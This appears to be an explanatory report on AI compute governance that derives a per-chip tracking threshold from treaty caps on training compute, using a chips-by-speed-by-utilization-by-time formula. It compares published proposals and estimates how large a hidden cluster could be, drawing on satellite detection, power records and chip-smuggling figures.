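# Deriving a per-chip coverage threshold from a treaty cap on training compute

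## Training caps, chip performance and the units that connect them

A training cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to make one AI model. During training, chips run multiplications and additions over a large body of data, and software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call the total number of these operations "training compute". Models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and in 2025 several groups published plans for international agreements that would forbid training above a fixed total. Earlier arms control agreements also set numerical limits, such as the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974.

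Some of the drafters would prefer to cap capability directly, including a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model may already exist. A developer can estimate the operation count before the run begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also argues for limiting operations rather than capability, because tests for dangerous capabilities miss the failures that nobody thought to test for. Both papers acknowledge that the count is a rough proxy, since better data or algorithms can make a model more capable with fewer operations.

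### Why a cap on operations needs a rule about hardware

The total number of operations used in training is hard to inspect. Nobody can determine it from a finished model with any certainty, and inspectors cannot audit the logs of a data center they do not know exists. Chips are easier to inspect because they are physical objects and few companies make the advanced ones. Each chip can perform a limited number of operations per second, so a count of chips puts an upper bound on the training that anyone could have done in a given time.

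*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the use of known chips could be accounted for. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did. Verifiers check the register, for instance by re-running some of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This method covers only chips on the register. A hidden cluster, meaning a group of chips that inspectors do not know about, could be used to break the cap even if every declared site accounted for its chip-hours.

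In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. They conclude that the agreement must specify which types of chip to track. The coverage threshold is the performance level at or above which every chip falls under the tracking rules. One way to derive it from the cap is to find the weakest chip that could still finish a forbidden training run in the time available, if used in the largest group that might escape notice.

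### Operations, speeds and formats

A cap on a training run is set in FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of additions and multiplications the run takes. A chip's performance is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. One TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s.

The usual notation makes totals and rates easy to confuse. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note on the 2023 US executive order on AI (since rescinded), uses "FLOPs" for both of the order's thresholds. The model threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, while the data center threshold is a rate of 10^20 operations per second. A data center with that threshold rate, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The word "compute" is also ambiguous, because it refers both to the hardware and to the amount of calculation,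 as LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains.

Chip makers advertise a rated peak speed, which is the speed the chip would reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait for data. Real training reaches only a fraction of that speed, and this fraction is called utilization. The rated speed also depends on the number format. The chip represents each number with sixteen binary digits in 16-bit arithmetic and with eight in 8-bit arithmetic. Shorter numbers are less precise but easier to multiply, and many AI chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

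Chip performance is commonly compared with that of the H100, a data-center chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Its data sheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, with a footnote that the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the software has set those values to zero. Training seldom uses this shortcut, and without it the speed is 989 TFLOP/s. The MIRI group's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses this lower figure as one H100-equivalent.

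Their draft also gives the yardstick in a second unit, total processing performance or TPP, which US export rules use. The definition is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip performs per second, in trillions and without sparsity. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of two, so "2 × MacTOPS" is simply the speed in TFLOP/s. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

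TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824

In 8-bit arithmetic the H100 runs at 1,979 TFLOP/s without sparsity, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832, the same apart from rounding. That is the point of multiplying by the bit length: a chip doesn't score higher merely because its maker quotes the speed in a shorter format. (The number 15,824 appears twice in the draft treaty, which can mislead. It is the TPP of one H100 and also the combined speed, in TFLOP/s, of sixteen of them. The match is an accident of there being sixteen chips and sixteen bits.)

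The cap adjusts for number format differently from TPP. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or the raw number in the format used, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, so an H100 can deliver 989 trillion countable operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, which lets it reach the cap in half the time. Its TPP is the same in both formats. There is therefore no single conversion rate between TPP and FLOP, and anyone deriving a chip threshold from a cap has to specify which format they assume.

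It is easy to mix number formats when converting a compute limit into a chip count. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets one of its limits at 10^18 FLOP/s and equates this, "very roughly", with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. The H100 figure is right for 16-bit arithmetic. The B200 figure implies 10,000 TFLOP/s per chip, which the B200 approaches only in 4-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit it runs at about 2,250 TFLOP/s, so the same limit corresponds to about 440 chips. The B200 figure is defensible in the essay because the passage concerns chips that run finished models, where short formats are common, but it would be off by a factor of four as a rule for inspectors.

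For training, a chip needs memory and fast links to its neighbors as well as speed. Scher and colleagues judge that these matter less overall than operations per second. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider them too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger and would keep them for secondary checks. Leaving them out of the main unit is reasonable, but two chips with equal TPP can differ a good deal in how useful they are for a large run.

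### The published caps

Four proposals give numerical thresholds: the three already mentioned and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, which Koopmanschap and Barten list alongside the others. The last column of the table converts each hardware limit to a number of H100s, at 989 TFLOP/s each.

| Proposal | Training cap (FLOP) | Reporting, approval or licensing from (FLOP) | Limit on hardware or speed | In H100s |
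|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Larger clusters only in declared, monitored facilities | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | License above 10^17 FLOP/s; ban above 10^19 FLOP/s | about 100; about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Extra verification for connected clusters from 10^18 FLOP/s; ban on running a model above 10^20 FLOP/s | about 1,000; about 100,000 |

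Two entries need clarification. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten are the ones who describe it as a strict cap, although Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and presumably knows what the earlier one meant. The 10^20 FLOP/s limit in Aguirre restricts how fast an AI system may compute while producing output, not the size of a cluster, so it implies little about how many chips someone may own.

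The caps also differ in what they count. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they set a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Aguirre counts more widely, including the computation used to prepare data and, if a small model learned from the output of a large one, the computation used to train the large model. A run could therefore stay under 10^27 FLOP on a narrower count but exceed it on Aguirre's.

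Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Around the start of 2026, the group put the largest known training runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is one five-hundredth of that, a cap of 10^25 is one-fiftieth, and a cap of 10^27 is twice that. Larger runs may well have taken place during 2026, since developers publish little and confident estimates exist for only some models.

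The MIRI group deliberately set its cap low because nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would take, and because algorithms will have improved by the time any treaty enters into force. The cap is below the training compute of models that anyone can already download. MIRI puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. By its estimate, a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. Aguirre's cap was above the training compute of every existing system when the essay appeared in March 2025. The published caps span a factor of a thousand, and that spread will carry over to any coverage threshold derived from them.

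### Rules on the run, the cluster and the chip

A treaty of this kind needs rules for training runs, clusters and individual chips. The training-run rule caps the number of operations used to train a model. The cluster rule limits how much combined capacity may remain unsupervised. The chip rule determines which chips inspectors track from the factory onward.

The rules for training runs are fairly well specified. The drafts give a number, a unit and a method of counting, and the remaining disputes are about bookkeeping.

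The cluster limit of Scher and colleagues applies to any set of chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips belong to one set if they share a site, if the links between their housings exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly to suit their caps on training compute. At 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the 10^24 cap. In 16-bit arithmetic, both times double. Someone with an undeclared but legal cluster could therefore enter the monitored range, but reaching the cap would be impractical. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues admit that the limit would be hard to enforce, and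 MIRI says that a cluster of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring data centers from 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents and conclude that there isn't enough information yet to choose.

The proposals are vaguer about which chips to cover. Scher and Thiergart defer, "for the sake of simplicity", to the criteria in US export controls, which look at a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centers. They leave a fuller analysis of what should count as an AI chip to future work, and note that the US government had already had to revise its criteria once because the definition was hard to get right.

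Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose tamper-resistant processors that would sit beside AI chips and verify or restrict what the chips do, which also requires deciding which chips to cover. They say their report "cannot realistically provide specific answers", because the choice depends on the policy goal, current technology and the assessment of risk. They do think a workable definition is possible, and they have some evidence from US export controls. After the United States revised its export definition in October 2023, buyers who had been legally getting around the rule turned to smuggling, which suggests that the new definition covered the chips they most wanted at the time. Aarne and Petrie rightly treat that definition as only a starting point, since the smuggling doesn't show whether the chips it leaves out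 could, in large enough numbers, complete a training run that a treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten say that an agreement must name the chips it tracks, but they analyze only specialized AI accelerators and leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to further research.

Scher and colleagues try to avoid distinguishing AI chips from other chips because, they write, there is no bright line between them. Their draft treaty instead requires monitoring for any cluster that could train or run AI models and whose total capacity exceeds the limit, whatever the hardware is called. This works well for hardware that an inspector can examine on site, but less well where the draft requires parties to track all newly produced AI chips from fabrication to installation and forbids transferring any without authorization. Those duties apply to single chips before any cluster exists, so someone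 at the factory has to know which chips qualify. The draft defines an AI chip as a circuit "designed primarily for AI computations", possibly also including other hardware that people can repurpose, and notes that an annex would need to make the definition more precise.

The commentary on the cluster limit comes closest to giving a number. The parties would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent, to stop private citizens from assembling an undeclared cluster out of loose chips. The wording could refer to the size of the chip or the size of the sale, and the authors give no calculation. They do not require registration because they expect few loose H100-class chips to remain once the parties have cataloged every cluster.

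That expectation applies to chips as fast as an H100. If the figure refers to individual chips, a chip half as fast would not be monitored at all, yet 10,000 of them add up to 5,000 H100-equivalents, more than 300 times the cluster limit. The treaty would forbid such a cluster, but inspectors would have no sales records to detect it with. This matters only if those chips could reach 10^24 FLOP before someone found them.

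## The calculation from a training cap to the weakest chip

Ten thousand chips, each half as fast as an H100, could reach a training cap of 10^24 FLOP in under six days. Their combined peak speed is about 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If training uses 40% of that, the cluster performs about 2 × 10^18 operations per second and reaches the cap in about 506,000 seconds. A rule that tracked only chips at least as fast as an H100 would therefore miss chips that could be used to break the treaty within a week. Working backward from the cap with the same arithmetic gives the chip speed at which tracking would have to start.

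### The formula

The training that a cluster can do is the product of four quantities:

training done (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilization × time (seconds)

To find the weakest chip that could break a cap, set the training done equal to the cap and solve for the speed:

coverage threshold = training cap / (number of chips × utilization × time)

The threshold speed per chip is the training cap divided by the product of the number of chips, their utilization and the training time. The number of chips is the largest group that could stay hidden, and the time is the longest that a hidden run could last. Chips at exactly the threshold speed would reach the cap on the last day. Slower chips could not reach it in time, so the treaty does not need to cover them. An error in any input changes the threshold by the same factor, up or down. Doubling the number of chips,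 the utilization or the time halves the threshold, and a cap ten times higher gives a threshold ten times higher.

The formula rearranges one that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used to plan inspections. In that scheme, AI chips save occasional snapshots of whatever model they are training, and inspectors check a random sample of chips for snapshots from forbidden runs. A run that uses many chips is easy to hit with a random sample, so the hard case is the run that uses the fewest. Shavit computes that minimum as

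H / (aT)

where H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of operations one chip performs per day, and T is the length of the run in days. Shavit fixes the type of chip and solves for how many the run needs. A coverage threshold comes from fixing how many there are and solving for the type.

Shavit works this out for three existing language models and three larger projected ones, with the H100's speed rounded to 10^15 FLOP/s:

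| Model | Training FLOP | H100-days | H100s needed to train it in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 | 10 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 5.76 × 10^23 | 6,670 | 19 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29,600 | 82 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 115,000 | 314 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | 1.47 million | 4,030 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10^28 | 150 million | 412,000 |

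For a cap of exactly 10^24 FLOP, which is not in Shavit's table, the same method gives 32 H100s.

The H100-days column treats chips and days as interchangeable. GPT-3's 3,640 H100-days could be about ten chips for a year or 3,640 chips for one day. Shavit assumes that training divides perfectly among any number of chips and that every chip runs at its full rated speed. Shavit calls this conservative, and for a verifier it is, because it gives the smallest cluster that could conceivably do the training. The utilization term corrects for the assumption of full speed. At 40% utilization, the 32 H100s become about 80.

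The assumed run length matters much more for hidden chips than in a plan for inspecting known sites. Shavit finds that under his inspection scheme, stretching a run over more months to use fewer chips improves the chance of evasion by less than 5%, because inspectors sample each chip more often over the longer period. Inspectors do not sample hidden chips, so sampling does not offset the advantage of a longer run. A hidden run that lasts twice as long needs only half as many chips, or chips half as fast.

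### The baseline case, step by step

The baseline case assumes a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 hidden chips, 40% utilization and a one-year run. The arithmetic is new and doesn't come from any of the published proposals.

1. Time: 365 days × 86,400 seconds = 3.15 × 10^7 seconds
2. Useful chip-seconds: 10,000 × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 1.26 × 10^11
3. Threshold: 10^24 / (1.26 × 10^11) = 7.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 7.9 TFLOP/s
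4. As TPP, in 16-bit arithmetic: 7.93 × 16 = 127

A chip at this threshold is less than one percent as fast as an H100. Ten thousand of them add up to about 80 H100-equivalents, the same figure that Shavit's method gave when adjusted for 40% utilization.

Number format changes the result by up to a factor of two. Steps 3 and 4 assume that the hidden cluster trains in 16-bit arithmetic. Under the counting rule of Scher and colleagues, a chip that runs twice as fast in 8-bit could reach the cap with a 16-bit speed of only 4.0 TFLOP/s (a TPP of 63). The drafters of the treaty's chip annex would have to choose between TPP thresholds of 127 and 63, and the lower is safer if 8-bit training is practical on weak hardware.

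The 7.9 TFLOP/s threshold also leaves no margin for detection. A chip at that speed finishes the forbidden run on day 365, so if a treaty tracks only chips at or above it, a slightly slower chip can complete almost the whole run in the same time without being tracked. Shavit has a similar problem with known chips. A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip saved it after the run had passed H, and a run that stops just past H leaves almost no time to save one. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least 2H and notes that a verifier can compensate by halving H in the calculation. A verifier who wants to catch a run before it finishes can likewise aim at a fraction of H. Both adjustments also apply to the coverage threshold. Halving the cap in the numerator, for example, lowers the baseline threshold to 4.0 TFLOP/s.

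### Other caps and other cluster sizes

The next table keeps the one-year run and 40% utilization but varies the other two inputs. Each entry is a threshold in 16-bit TFLOP/s, with the equivalent number of H100s in brackets. The figures are again this report's own calculations.

| Training cap (FLOP) | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 79 (0.08) | 7.9 (0.008) | 0.79 (0.0008) |
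| 10^25 | 790 (0.8) | 79 (0.08) | 7.9 (0.008) |
| 10^26 | 7,900 (8) | 790 (0.8) | 79 (0.08) |
| 10^27 | 79,000 (80) | 7,900 (8) | 790 (0.8) |

The entries repeat along the diagonals because the threshold depends only on the ratio of cap to cluster size. MIRI says that 100,000 chips doing a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips doing a 10^24 FLOP run, and counts this as a reason for higher caps, though it did not give it much weight. Both examples give a threshold of 79 TFLOP/s, so a treaty with the higher cap could track exactly the same chips as one with the lower cap, while its inspectors looked for a cluster a hundred times larger.

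With 10,000 hidden chips, a cap of 10^26 FLOP gives a threshold of about 790 TFLOP/s per chip, four-fifths of an H100. A rule that tracks H100-class chips and ignores everything weaker comes close to matching its cap only when the cap is about this high. At 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is less than a tenth of an H100.

At 10^27 FLOP, the cap that both Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues propose, the threshold is 7,900 TFLOP/s. That is eight times the speed of an H100 and about three and a half times that of a B200 in 16-bit arithmetic. Taken literally, this threshold would require the treaty to track only chips at least that fast. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and need eight years to reach the cap. Solving the formula for the number of chips gives about 80,000 H100s for a one-year run. A treaty with this cap therefore depends much more on inspectors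 finding a cluster of that size than on the choice of a per-chip threshold.

Such a treaty may still need to track chips, because the assumption that at most 10,000 H100s could stay hidden may depend on tracking them. If sales of H100s left no record, a buyer could collect 80,000 as easily as 10,000, unless someone noticed the building, the power supply or the staff. The same problem affects every entry in the table. Chips below a treaty's threshold trade freely, so the formula must use an estimate of how many could be hidden when nobody keeps records of them. An estimate based on missing shipments of tracked chips would therefore be the wrong input.

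### Checking the method against the published limits

The run times that Scher and colleagues give for their limit of 16 H100s come from the same relation, with time as the unknown. On their assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they describe as realistic but optimistic, the cluster does useful work at

16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Dividing 10^22 FLOP by this speed gives 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Dividing 10^24 FLOP by it gives 731 days, or two years. Both results match the draft treaty's figures. MIRI separately gives 730 days for the second and says a run that long would be unprecedented and might be detectable.

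This match confirms only the arithmetic, because the inputs differ from those of the baseline case. With the baseline's 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Applying the draft's assumptions to 10,000 hidden chips running for one year gives a threshold of 3.2 TFLOP/s in 16-bit terms, or a TPP of 51, compared with 127 in the baseline. Two reasonable sets of technical assumptions thus give thresholds that differ by a factor of two and a half, even with the same hidden cluster size and run length.

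Other proposals also pair a total in FLOP with a speed in FLOP/s. Dividing the total by the speed gives the implied run length, which is the time a cluster at the speed limit would take to reach the total. This works only where the speed limit applies to a cluster that could do the training. The times below are this report's own calculations and use the number format of the speed limit.

| Proposal | Total (FLOP) | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | What the speed limit applies to | Time at full speed | Time at 40% utilization |
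|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, cap | 1.58 × 10^16 | Clusters outside monitored facilities | 2.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27, cap | 10^19 | Processing speed | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25, license | 10^17 | Processing speed | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre | 10^25, reporting | 10^18 | Running models; also connected clusters | 116 days | 289 days |
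| Aguirre | 10^27, cap | 10^20 | Speed at which a model produces output | (116 days) | – |

The last row is in brackets because its speed limit applies to producing output, so the result isn't a training time.

Aguirre's lower pair is more informative. According to a note in the essay, the training figure of 10^25 FLOP is what a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would compute in "several months", which fits the 116 days. But 10^25 FLOP is only where reporting starts. A cluster just small enough to avoid Aguirre's extra verification would take 32 years at full speed to reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP.

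The three-year figure for Miotti and colleagues is less certain because the speed limits behind it may not apply to training clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list them under processing speed, a heading that also covers Aguirre's limit on producing output. If they do apply to training, a cluster of about 10,000 H100s, the largest the plan would permit under license, would need at least three years to reach the plan's cap. An unlicensed cluster running at a hundredth of that speed would need 317 years.

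Long implied run lengths are reassuring only about developers who obey the cluster limit. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would exceed that limit in most of these plans, and a chip threshold is a way to make such a cluster hard to assemble.

### The lowest cap decides

Some treaties have more than one cap. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and cap further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10^23 FLOP. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The parameters of many of these models are public, so it is too late to stop people from using them, but the lower cap is meant to stop anyone from changing them substantially.

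Training a new model and improving a downloaded one can use the same chips, and an inspector who doesn't know that a cluster exists can't know which its operators are doing. If the treaty is to prevent both, its chip threshold has to be derived from the smaller compute limit, 10^23 FLOP. Spread over 10,000 hidden chips running for a year at 40% utilization, that limit gives 0.79 TFLOP/s per chip, or a TPP of about 13. This is a tenth of the baseline threshold and less than a thousandth of an H100's TPP.

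The lower cap also exposes a gap in the draft's reasoning about clusters. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to break the main cap but only 73 days to break the cap on further training. Neither the draft nor MIRI's explanation of its thresholds gives the 73-day figure. Ten weeks is an ordinary length for a training run, so a cluster small enough to be legal outside monitored facilities could carry out training that the treaty forbids.

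The draft also has a third, lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, at which monitoring begins. Putting it into the formula would give 0.079 TFLOP/s, but a chip rule should follow the lowest total that the parties intend to make unreachable, and 10^22 is not meant to be. Scher and colleagues accept that people could feasibly reach it on undeclared chips. They treat it as a point at which developers must ask for approval, and rely on the higher caps to keep dangerous models from being built.

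Other plans set no separate cap for further training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues require a license for any modification that increases a model's capability, whatever its size in FLOP, so their rule provides no number for the formula. Aguirre applies the 10^27 cap to the combined computation of the original and later training. The numerator is then what remains of the cap after the original training. Someone who started from a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known runs at the start of 2026, would reach the cap with another 5 × 10^26, so the chip threshold would halve. For a model already close to the cap, the remainder could be very small. In practice, the relevant starting point is the largest model whose parameters a hidden group could obtain.

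Caps can also change. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately for thirty days if waiting would be a security risk. After that, the change needs the approval of the treaty's Executive Council. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. A cap can be lowered with one decision, but applying a lower chip threshold to match means finding chips that buyers acquired legally, and without any record, when those chips were below the threshold. It would be safer to derive the threshold from the lowest cap that the parties expect to need while those chips remain usable.

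### From a chip threshold back to a cap

The formula also runs in the other direction. Suppose that negotiators have already agreed on which chips to track, perhaps by borrowing a definition from export controls. Everything just below that threshold remains untracked, and the lowest cap that the rule can support is the amount of training that those chips could do:

lowest supportable cap = number of chips × coverage threshold × utilization × time

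With 10,000 hidden chips running for one year at 40% utilization, raising the chip threshold by 1 TFLOP/s raises the lowest supportable cap by 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP. A rule that covers chips from 10 TFLOP/s can support a cap as low as about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One that starts at 100 TFLOP/s can support a cap as low as about 1.3 × 10^25, slightly above the 10^25 ceiling in the plan of Al Ramiah and colleagues. If the draft treaty's "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent refers to single chips, the lowest cap it can support is about 1.25 × 10^26, which is 125 times the draft's actual cap.

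Shavit's scheme has this limit because it covers specialized data-center chips but not consumer graphics cards, such as those in gaming computers. It also can't cover many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023, because they lack the necessary security features and governments may be unable to locate them. Shavit writes that these unmonitored sources together present "an implicit lower bound" on the size of run that the system can verifiably detect. Shavit doesn't put a number on the bound, but the inverse formula gives one for any assumed stock of hidden chips.

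The bound affects how to read Shavit's estimate of the staff required. Suppose there were ten million AI chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100. Shavit calculates that about 232 inspectors could then catch a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its completion, with 90% probability. That is somewhat fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the inspectors can sample only chips they know about. If 10,000 chips at 79 TFLOP/s or more were missing from their list, someone could use them to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, and no inspector would be sent to check them.

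Shavit's remark covers two kinds of hidden chip, but the formula for the coverage threshold accounts only for those too weak to be tracked. It assumes that inspectors know where every chip above the threshold is. A fast chip that went missing before tracking began adds far more computing power to a hidden cluster than a weak one does. In the baseline case, the treaty tracks every chip of 7.9 TFLOP/s or more to keep 10,000 weaker chips from reaching 10^24 FLOP in a year, but 80 missing H100s could do the same amount of training. Scher and colleagues make the related point that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just from their share of the world's stock. A low threshold is therefore worthwhile only if the inspectors' count of fast chips is accurate to within a few dozen.

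## How large a hidden cluster to assume

The baseline case assumes a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips. A verifier can check this number against research on how small a data center must be for outsiders to overlook it, and against attempts to trace AI chips from the factory to their owners. Most of these studies give their results in megawatts or H100-equivalents, and none of them counts weak chips. Before using them to set a coverage threshold, a verifier has to decide whether a hidden cluster's size would be limited by chips, electricity, total computing speed or money.

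### How small a site outsiders can detect

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, with each H100-equivalent drawing about one kilowatt. The largest site draws 10 MW, nearly all of which turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat reveals the site. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual in a satellite image.

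Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable and that detection becomes much harder below that. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents uses air-cooled chillers, which many ordinary commercial buildings also have. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container with the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of US commercial buildings.

Electricity records lead to a similar conclusion. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim (2023) of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, probably an undercount. Other customers with the same steady demand include smelters, chip factories and at least some of the 137 cryptocurrency mines identified by the US government. Inspectors could plausibly work through a list of that length. But the same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, and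 millions of other businesses use about as much power. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation to see its records, whereas they can use satellites without anyone's permission. The two methods detect different signs, so using both shortens the list of suspects more than using either alone.

These findings apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated and note that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than published research suggests.

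Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about large clusters. They expect intelligence and police agencies to find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. They argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized and because frontier development takes thousands of them. The last reason only weakly supports their own cap, since about 80 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is much closer to the 16 that MIRI considers too few to monitor reliably than to the thousands their argument assumes.

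### The classifier behind the 10 MW figure

The claim that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), software that uses satellite images to classify sites as data centers or not. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

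The sample therefore included no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, or roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100s. The classifier could begin to fail anywhere in that gap, so 10 MW is a cautious reading of the result rather than a measured limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained. If there were thirty, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, which may matter more for a search. A classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a hundred would produce 10,000 false leads per million buildings examined. Even with a larger sample, researchers could test the software only on data centers whose locations are already known, and these may look different from the ones a treaty's inspectors would need to find.

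The paper acknowledges that its figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis of open sources. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not to establish the smallest site anyone could detect. That seems right for sites that are not deliberately hidden. It is less reassuring for a verifier looking for hidden sites, because the study provides no evidence that a 10 MW site of that kind would be found.

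### Chips without a known owner or location

Chip records can be used to limit the possible size of a hidden cluster, whatever its building looks like, because the cluster can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's ownership data cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. The other 4.5 million consist of 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder. They estimate that on the order of a million chips would still be unaccounted for, and take this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

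The "chips" in these figures are probably H100-equivalents. When Epoch AI corrected an error in its ownership data in April 2026, it described about 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The distinction between chips and H100-equivalents matters in a formula that takes a chip count, because a B200 counts as more than two H100-equivalents and an older A100 as about a third of one.

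Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million. It looked only for large sites, so a broader search would find more, but the group told 404 Media for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some data centers are too obscure to turn up in news, rumors or existing databases. It added that the many sites under 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. At one kilowatt per H100, 100 MW powers 100,000 H100s, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out.

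Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can leave recorded channels while a government is trying to stop them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. (Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed. For NVIDIA's data-center chips this gives practically the same count as 16-bit speed.)

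The figure combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases, giving a median of about 530,000 chips. The second multiplies the number of vendors inside China by the number of chips each one sells, giving a median of about 700,000. The two ranges overlap a good deal, which is mildly reassuring, although both estimates rely partly on the same press reports.

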